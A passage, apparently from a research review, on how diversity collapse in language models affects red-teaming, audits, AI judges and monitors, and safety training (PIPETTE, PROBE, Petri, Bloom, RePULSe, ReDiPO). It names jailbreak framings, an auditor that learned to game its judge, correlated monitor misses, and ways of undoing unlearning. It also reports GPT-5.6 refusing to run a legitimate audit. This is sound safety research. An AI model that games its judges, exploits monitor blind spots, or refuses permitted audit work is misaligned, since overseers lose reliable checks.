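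The kinds of prompt that succeeded also changed. Prompts that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while prompts that asked for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%. At the last update, however, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in run 1 and 32% in run 3, although both runs had kept the same share of their embedding diversity. A developer who tracked only embeddings would not have known that most of run 1's successes came from one strategy.

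Early checks could also mislead. In two of the three runs, diversity first rose to 141% and 166% of its starting level, and it fell clearly below 75% in all three only near the end. Tava stopped training after seeing some of these late results, which makes the final figures somewhat less reliable. *Attacker Diversity Reduction* also had no comparison run with a fixed target. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), reports that updating the target delays the narrowing but does not prevent it.

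Some trained generators lose less diversity than this. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), successful prompts from an untrained Qwen3-8B model were only slightly more diverse than those from the best trained versions. The more successful trained versions also tended to write more diverse prompts.

### Rewards for new kinds of failure

The simplest remedy is a novelty reward, which gives the generator extra credit for prompts unlike its earlier ones. *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that such rewards encourage diversity at first but lose their effect as training continues. A generator can earn the reward by rewording a few familiar strategies. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports this for instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, and finds that coverage of new attacks stops growing during training. Its method keeps a running dictionary of strategies and rewards prompts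 that go beyond them. Novelty rewards can also make training unstable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that such a reward improved some generators but made others collapse.

Beutel and colleagues instead gave each test its own goal. A language model first lists many specific kinds of misbehaviour, along with a question for judging each one, such as whether an answer explains how to embezzle money. The generator earns reward only for achieving the goal of that test, so success at embezzlement prompts does not count towards any other goal. Its input also includes its previous attempts, and it earns more reward for succeeding with a different style or tactic.

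Another approach is to keep an archive of successful prompts. *AutoPI* (2026) describes an early example, Rainbow Teaming, which lays out a grid of risk categories and attack styles and tries to find a successful prompt for every cell. This keeps one common strategy from crowding out the others, but the archive can only include categories its designers thought of. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) measured coverage of 108 combinations of nine risks and 12 strategies. Its first 500 successful tests covered more than 95 combinations in one of two test settings and more than 65 in the other. Google's red-teaming of Gemini 4 also rewards new manipulation techniques, but according to *AutoPI*, Google has not published coverage figures.

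In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show why coverage matters more than the number of failures. They trained a small model, the auditor, to pose as a customer of a simulated flight-booking assistant, which had to follow 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars. The auditor earned full credit the first time the assistant broke a given rule in a conversation, half credit the second time and nothing after that. The full reward also favoured violations of rules that the auditor had rarely caused the assistant to break, and messages that a real customer might send. The table shows results from 50 new conversations per auditor.

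| Auditor | Rules broken at least once | Violations per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 1 of 20 | 28 |
| Larger model without this training | 7 of 20 | 620 |
| GRPO, with reduced credit for repeats only | 11 of 20 | 1,914 |
| GRPO, with the full reward | 12 of 20 | 1,176 |
| DPO, with the full reward | 12 of 20 | 836 |

The auditor that recorded the most violations covered one fewer rule than an auditor that recorded less than half as many. In another comparison, replacing the credit for each rule with a general diversity reward reduced coverage from nine rules to seven, even though it produced the most violations of any method in that test.

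The best auditors still missed eight rules, mainly because the assistant rarely went beyond searching for flights. It cannot break rules about bookings if it never makes one, however varied the customer's messages are. A fixed script matched the trained auditors' coverage when an expert had specified what would trigger each rule. Trained auditors are therefore most useful when nobody knows how to trigger the failures.

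### How Petri and Bloom vary their scenarios

Petri and Bloom are open-source tools that use language models to run entire audits. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute also uses it. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops Petri.

Each Petri audit starts from a seed, a short written instruction describing a situation to explore. According to Anthropic, an auditor model then talks to the target model, invents tools and their results, and can roll the conversation back to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript. Most of the planned variety comes from the seeds. Anthropic's researchers brainstorm a wide range of situations, drawing on real incidents and other safety research, and then drop redundant ideas (*Petri 2.0*, 2026). That release added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181, and Meridian Labs'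 *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 in the current version.

In the tests published with Petri 2.0, two auditor models from different companies each ran every seed once. Three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored all 362 transcripts for each target model. The tests cover many situations, but two conversations per seed would usually miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred attempts at that seed.

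*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model shows one named behaviour, and has a diversity setting that controls how many of its test scenarios are distinct. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. If results within each group of five had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 tests would provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones.

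The model that writes the scenarios also affects what an audit covers. Gupta and colleagues had four models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more that leaned Democratic and Kimi K2 wrote more that leaned conservative. None of the four wrote many questions about culture. Using several models would have balanced the political slant, but the audit would still have had few questions about culture.

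Audit results also depend on which auditor holds the conversations. Gupta and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction to become more and more upbeat, then had four auditors run the same scenarios. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the instructed model scored only one point higher on a ten-point scale than the same model without the instruction. With the other three auditors, the gap was about six points.

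Safety training can also leave gaps in an audit. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used GPT-5.6 as one of the auditors to test whether other models comply with harmful requests. GPT-5.6 refused to carry out the audit in two of the three test conditions, so there were no results for those two.

### Do different models give the same answers?

A second model adds most to a check when it differs from the first. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average embedding similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases.

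Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 might come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that 50 answers picked at random would come from about 22. The result is therefore closer to complete separation between models than to complete mixing.

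Their objection to the missing baseline weakens the original finding but does not refute it. Pairs of answers in the original data passed the similarity threshold two to three times as often as pairs known to express different ideas. Neither study has a reliable human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. It is therefore unclear whether models' answers are more alike than people's answers to the same prompts would be.

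Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether better prompts could restore variety. Asking for a metaphor in the voice of a poet known for startling imagery made the answers' embeddings much more varied. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Asking a model for more varied tests may likewise produce more varied text without many new kinds of test.

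### Judges that share a model's mistakes

A judge that shares a model's false belief will mark the model's mistake as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The judges marked the written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The multiple-choice answers showed each model's actual accuracy and how much its mistakes resembled each judge's.

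The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67%. In the multiple-choice test, the small Qwen model was actually right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

An obvious reply is that good models resemble each other because they are right. Two models that each answer 95% of questions correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues therefore measured similarity with a score called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

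CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has n options, then

Expected agreement = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

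A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose two models agree on 90% of questions with four options each, and are always certain of their answers. If both are right 95% of the time, their expected agreement is 90.3% and their CAPA is −0.03, so there is no sign of shared mistakes. If both are right only 80% of the time, their expected agreement is 65.3% and their CAPA is 0.71, so they often make the same mistake.

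Some models may still earn higher scores simply because they are more accurate. When Goel and colleagues also controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Shared correctness therefore explains part of the pattern but not all of it. The study does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores, and all nine judges were open models from 2024.

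Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even though every comparison paired models from different developers. Question difficulty alone did not seem to explain this, because similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions. Errors in the answer key could explain some of it, since capable models might agree on an answer that the key wrongly marks as incorrect. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes to it.

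Judges can also make errors that distort the tests. In PROBE, a language model judged whether the booking assistant had broken four of the rules. The initial check of this judge covered only whether its verdicts were consistent. Two people who labelled 208 cases almost always agreed with each other, but the judge matched them in only 39.6%. During GRPO training, the judge's reports of a missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A program that checked the same rule confirmed none of these violations, so the auditor had learned to trigger the judge's mistake. Rechecking the results without the judge lowered the best auditors' coverage from 12 rules to 11.

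Judges can do much better on other tasks. In Bloom, Claude Opus 4.1's scores for 40 transcripts had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, although Bloom's developers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying this model's errors. A judge needs to be checked against human labels separately for each behaviour it is meant to detect.

### What a second monitor adds

Shared mistakes matter most when developers rely on several monitors to catch what a single one would miss. If the first monitor misses a share m₁ of bad outputs, and the second misses a share s of those, the share that gets past both is m₁ · s. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of bad outputs on its own. If their misses are independent, s is 10%, and only 1% of bad outputs get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, s is 50%, and 5% get past both.

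| Monitors | Bad outputs that get past both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Each misses 10%, independently | 10 |
| Each misses 10%, and the second misses half of what the first misses | 50 |
| One misses 10% and the other 20%, independently | 20 |

A weaker monitor that makes different mistakes can therefore be a better addition than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes. Choosing monitors from different companies may help, but the results from the 130 models suggest it does not guarantee independent mistakes.

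Developers can measure how often two monitors miss the same bad outputs by running both on known examples and counting how many get past both. With 200 examples and monitors that each miss 10%, they should expect about two shared misses if the monitors' errors are independent, and ten if half of each monitor's misses are shared. Developers can learn almost nothing about shared misses from how often the monitors agree on ordinary traffic. If one output in a thousand is bad and neither monitor raises false alarms, the two will agree on at least 99.98% of all outputs, whether or not they miss the same ones. Testing on known examples may still underestimate shared misses, because somebody has already caught those examples.

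### Scoring one answer at a time

A judge that sees one answer at a time cannot tell that a model's answers have become less varied. Suppose a model can give ten different answers to a prompt, each worth 8 out of 10. Its average score is 8 whether it gives all ten equally often or always gives the same one. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a real system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

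AI judges may also prefer one of two equally good answers for no good reason. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from language models and reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. Some of this drop would occur with any judge, because correlations shrink when the ratings hardly differ. But if a developer trains a model on such scores, even arbitrary preferences between equally good answers can narrow its outputs.

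Bloom includes a second judge that reads the results of a set of tests together and rates their diversity. Its ratings rose and fell with the diversity setting, so it could detect variations on the same scenarios. Detecting that a whole kind of scenario is missing is harder, because the judge would have to generate a kind of scenario that the model writing the tests did not.

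## Can training keep useful variety and still make harmful outputs rarer?

Some training methods make a model's answers more varied without a measurable rise in harmful ones, and others make bad outputs rarer with little or no reduction in average reward. The evidence comes from small models, and the main test of restored variety did not measure rare harmful outputs.

Training can in principle do both, because the variety of a model's answers and the probability of harm can change separately. The table compares four invented models. Each has one harmful answer and either 100 equally likely harmless answers or only one.

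| Harmless answers | Chance of the harmful answer | Entropy | Harmful answers per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, equally common | 1 in 100 | 4.62 nats | 10,000 |
| 100, equally common | 1 in a million | 4.61 nats | 1 |
| Always the same | 1 in 100 | 0.056 nats | 10,000 |
| Always the same | 1 in a million | 0.000015 nats | 1 |

A developer could remove nearly all of the first model's entropy without making harmful answers any rarer. Making those answers 10,000 times rarer would lower the model's entropy by only 0.01 nats.

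Training can make a model both less varied and more harmful. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, gave the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B a further round of ordinary DPO. The average number of distinct answers in ten samples fell from 5.2 to 3.7, and the share of harmful requests the model carried out rose from 22.5% to 36.7%.

### Narrowing a model on purpose

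A developer can try to make a model's answers nearly deterministic on subjects where it might reveal something it should not. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tried this for unlearning in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*.

They first showed that greedy decoding misses leaks. They took a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, sampled answers to questions about the books, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Judged by its greedy answers, the model seemed to have forgotten the books. From the sampled answers, they calculated an upper limit on each question's leak probability at 99% confidence, using a method like the rule of three that also allows for some leaks in the sample. The limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 samples per question, their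 usual number, that requires about 80 leaks, so leaks on these questions were fairly common. Some may have been lucky guesses, since the test did not include a model that had never been trained on the books.

Their remedy adds two entropy terms to the training loss:

Loss = unlearning loss + a · H(forget) − c · H(keep)

H(forget) is the model's average entropy per token on questions about the unwanted material, and H(keep) is its average entropy per token on other questions. The weights a and c are positive, and c is small. Training therefore pushes the model towards a single answer on questions about the unwanted material while maintaining variety elsewhere. The unlearning loss is negative preference optimization (NPO).

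They also change the temperature during use. The program switches to greedy decoding if the probability of the most likely token, averaged across positions, exceeds 0.9. Few answers to unrelated questions reach that threshold, so the switch barely affects their variety.

Scholten and colleagues tested this using Phi-1.5, a small model, on TOFU's invented authors. They scored leakage by how closely an answer's wording matched the correct answer's. As they increased a, the spread of scores among repeated answers approached zero. With a large enough c, answers to unrelated questions were more varied than after NPO alone. A general measure of the model's usefulness stayed between 0.47 and 0.51 at every setting they reported, compared with about 0.50 without the entropy terms.

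However, a more deterministic model has not necessarily forgotten anything. A spread of zero only means that every sample leaks as much as the greedy answer does. If the greedy answer is a harmless evasion, the model will repeat it, but a different question may still bring out the information. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fixed inputs. The temperature switch is also separate from the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights can leave it out.

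Later evidence supports this objection. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that NPO with an entropy penalty leaked slightly more than NPO alone. They sampled without truncation, whereas Scholten and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, which could have removed some rare leaks. Narrowing the output distribution can therefore control what a service reveals under fixed settings, but it is weak evidence that the information is gone.

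Their summary score for leakage is also insensitive to rare leaks. It adds twice the standard deviation to the average, so a model that revealed everything once in 1,000 answers and nothing otherwise would score only 0.064, compared with 1 for a model that always revealed everything.

### Training against rare bad outputs

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) introduce RePULSe, which trains a second model to keep finding bad outputs after they have become too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to sample often. RULE and PEARL also train on bad answers, but RULE relies on the model to produce them, and PEARL reuses the openings of earlier bad answers.

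The second model learns to imitate this distribution:

B(y | x) = P(y | x) · exp(−b · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

P is the model in training and b is a positive constant. The formula resembles the one for the best model under a KL penalty, and r and Z(x) have the same roles, but here an answer's probability rises as its reward falls. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, and that answer's reward is 10 lower than the others'. If b is 1, about 69% of answers drawn from B will be harmful. Because B changes with P, it continues to put extra weight on the bad outputs that the model is still most likely to give.

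Drawing exact samples from B is impractical, so the researchers use importance sampling, with the second model as the proposal distribution. They train the second model to minimise KL(B ‖ second model), which penalises it heavily for missing any kind of bad output. If the second model produced only one kind, the main model would learn to avoid only that kind.

The main model then minimises

Loss = −(average reward of its own answers) + a · (average of ln P(y | x) over answers from B)

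The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second term falls as the model gives less probability to the bad answers, and the weight *a* sets how much the second term counts compared with average reward.

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a task small enough to calculate the exact probability of a bad output. The small model DistilGPT2 had to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an output was bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the probability of bad outputs quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level. Average reward was nearly the same with all the methods.

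They then trained two chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They measured the rate of bad outputs and the average return, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. With the larger model, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the two than the alternatives did. With the smaller model, it did so only among versions with low rates of bad outputs. RePULSe achieved this with half as many updates to the main model, because it used half of its samples to search for bad outputs.

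RePULSe's advantage depended on how long the models trained. The researchers chose strong KL penalties so that training could finish on a small budget. With weaker penalties, RePULSe still beat the alternatives after the same number of passes through the data, but did much worse than alternatives given twice as many. A developer with limited computing power might therefore do better by training with an ordinary method for longer.

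The tests also could not measure very rare outputs. Each trained version of the larger model gave 10,000 test answers, so even if none were bad, the true rate of bad outputs could still have been about 1 in 3,300. Zhao and colleagues wanted to prevent failures as rare as one in a million, but only the two-token experiment could measure probabilities that low.

The same reward model guided the training and determined which test outputs counted as bad. If it gave a harmful answer a high score, RePULSe would not search for that answer and the test would not count it. An attack that searches for harmful prompt endings provided a partly separate check. The attack seemed to succeed less often against RePULSe models, but this check covered only ten prompts.

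RePULSe also leaves the developer with a model trained to produce bad outputs. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable model of this kind could do serious harm if someone stole or leaked it. An auditor might use the model as the proposal for importance sampling, but the audit could then miss any kind of harmful output that the model had not learned to produce during training.

Average reward does not show whether useful variety survived, so a developer who uses RePULSe would have to measure diversity separately.

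### Recovering answers from the base model

The method that Samuel, Chang and Iyyer propose, ReDiPO, takes missing answers from the base model and teaches them to the post-trained one:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from both models.
2. Have the post-trained model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style, keeping their content.
3. Remove answers that a safety judge, GPT-5.4 nano, labels unsafe, and those that a reward model scores well below the post-trained model's average.
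4. Score each remaining answer by its embedding distance from its nearest neighbour.
5. Pair answers with similar reward scores, label the more unusual one in each pair as preferred, and train with DPO on the pairs that differ most in diversity.

Matching the rewards matters because DPO learns from any difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If the unusual answers were also worse, the model would learn to give worse answers.

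The researchers used 5,535 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions. They measured diversity on NoveltyBench, where a classifier counts how many of ten answers are meaningfully different. They measured harm with direct requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. The table compares each base model with its post-trained version before and after ReDiPO.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten: base | Before | After | Harmful requests carried out: base | Before | After |
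|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 41.3% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 55.4% | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 52.5% | 22.5% | 19.2% |

All three models recovered more than half of the distinct answers they had lost. Asking for unusual answers in the prompt helped much less, raising Qwen's count only to 3.8. Most other abilities held up, but Llama correctly followed only 68% of IFEval prompts, down from 74%.

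The harm results are less certain because the 95% confidence intervals before and after ReDiPO overlap for every model. The percentages are consistent with a test of 240 requests, which would mean Qwen went from ten failures to seven. The results are fair evidence against a large increase in harm on direct requests, but they do not establish a decrease.

It is also unclear how much the safety filter contributed. It removed only 1% to 2% of the answers, probably because few people ask for anything dangerous when brainstorming. Samuel and colleagues tested versions of ReDiPO with some steps removed, but reported none without the safety filter.

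Another method, DDPO, increased variety but also made harmful outputs more common. It gives more weight to preferred answers that are unusual, and in this comparison it learned from stories written by people. It raised Qwen's count of distinct answers to 6.8, compared with 5.9 for a version of ReDiPO trained on the same story prompts. But the DDPO model carried out 29.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 7.5% for the ReDiPO model and 4.2% for the original. The DDPO model was also much worse at following instructions, so the increase in harmful outputs may be due to a general loss of earlier training rather than to the added variety.

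The researchers measured diversity from ten samples at temperature 1, but harm from only one greedy answer per request. If ReDiPO had restored a harmful answer that appears once in a thousand samples, this test would almost certainly have missed it. This matters because the new answers come from base models that carried out about half of the harmful requests.

All three models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes a remedy that starts in pretraining, by pairing documents with notes about their content. Post-training is then meant to preserve the variety of those notes while teaching the model to follow people's preferences.

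Developers can also change the reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues rescale rewards so that the best possible model gives substantial probability to every kind of high-reward answer. If the rewards were accurate, this would produce a model with many good answers and few bad ones. But if the reward model scored a harmful answer highly, that answer would also get substantial probability.

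### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in their work on typicality bias, needs no training. The user asks the model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. For example, the prompt might ask for five jokes about coffee, sampled at random from all the jokes the model could tell. The idea is that a collapsed model asked for one joke will usually give the same one, but its most likely list of jokes contains several different ones.

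When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. When they asked it to list states with a probability for each, the probabilities, averaged over ten attempts, roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

The next table gives embedding distance as a percentage, averaged over the models they tested.

| Task | One answer | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
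|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list produced 59% to 89% of the gain, and also asking for probabilities produced the rest. Average quality scores fell by one to three points out of 100. After DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity in poems with verbalized sampling, compared with 23.8% with ordinary prompts.

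*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of those answers when asked for up to 50, and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. A Llama model did slightly better with the probabilities. The paper concludes that verbalized sampling performs about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for every answer.

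Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling did not make models less safe. The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique* says they tested it on over 350 potentially risky prompts, and Analytics Vidhya reports refusal rates above 97%. At a rate of 97%, models would still fail to refuse about ten of 350 prompts. The test is some evidence against common failures, but it is too small to detect rare ones.

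Verbalized sampling could help an outside auditor who has only a chat window, since the prompt can also ask for answers that each have a probability below 10%. But the auditor should not treat the stated probabilities as failure rates. In the US states example, the stated probabilities matched web text, while the model actually named California 95% of the time.

### Variety in content, sameness in structure

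A model may score well on diversity and still repeat itself in ways the score does not capture. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined how stories open and how their mood rises and falls. Diversity in both collapsed, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve it. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies hidden preferences in the reward, such as slightly higher scores for one kind of ending. Rewarding varied words or embeddings would not necessarily counter this.

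The published ReDiPO outputs include a small example of this pattern. After ReDiPO, all ten of the Qwen model's ideas for a monster in a game about a child lost underground counted as distinct, compared with six before. The new monsters had more varied origins, but four of their names included "Glimmer" and three included "Gloom".

A model could give many different business plans but make the same dangerous assumption in all of them. A general diversity score might rise without revealing this. A safety auditor would need to label the features that matter, such as the assumptions behind a plan or the reasons for a refusal, and count how often each occurs.

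### What to measure before and after a change

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) observes that most evaluations assess diversity or quality separately. To make a safety decision, a developer needs to measure both diversity and harm on the same two versions of the model, using the sampling settings that users will have.

The harm test should draw repeated samples. Scholten and colleagues tested three small models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set, and found that greedy decoding consistently underestimated how toxic the models' answers were. The test also needs many requests. A developer would need about 3,200 independent requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.2% to 2.9%, the change ReDiPO appeared to make in Qwen.

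A model's overall rate of harmful answers can fall even as its answers to some requests become harmful. ReDiPO lowered Llama's overall rate, but the model gave harmful answers to seven requests it had previously handled safely. A developer should examine such cases and sample them repeatedly, because they may point to a behaviour that came back with the restored variety.

Developers should separately estimate how often rare outputs occur, for example by importance sampling. After using a method like ReDiPO, they should build a new proposal model (the model from which importance sampling draws its samples), because one designed for the old version may rarely produce the kinds of answer that training has restored.

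The developer should also measure diversity in several ways, by comparing wording, meaning and structure and by counting the distinct acceptable answers. The prompts should include sensitive requests as well as creative ones. ReDiPO's gains come from harmless prompts, so they do not show whether its refusals also became more varied.

If the developer has deliberately narrowed the model's outputs, the most informative test is to try to undo the narrowing. This means turning off any temperature switch and truncation, rewording the questions, and starting the model's answer with the first few words of the unwanted answer. If the model then gives the unwanted information more often than a model that never learned it would, the training has hidden the information rather than removed it.
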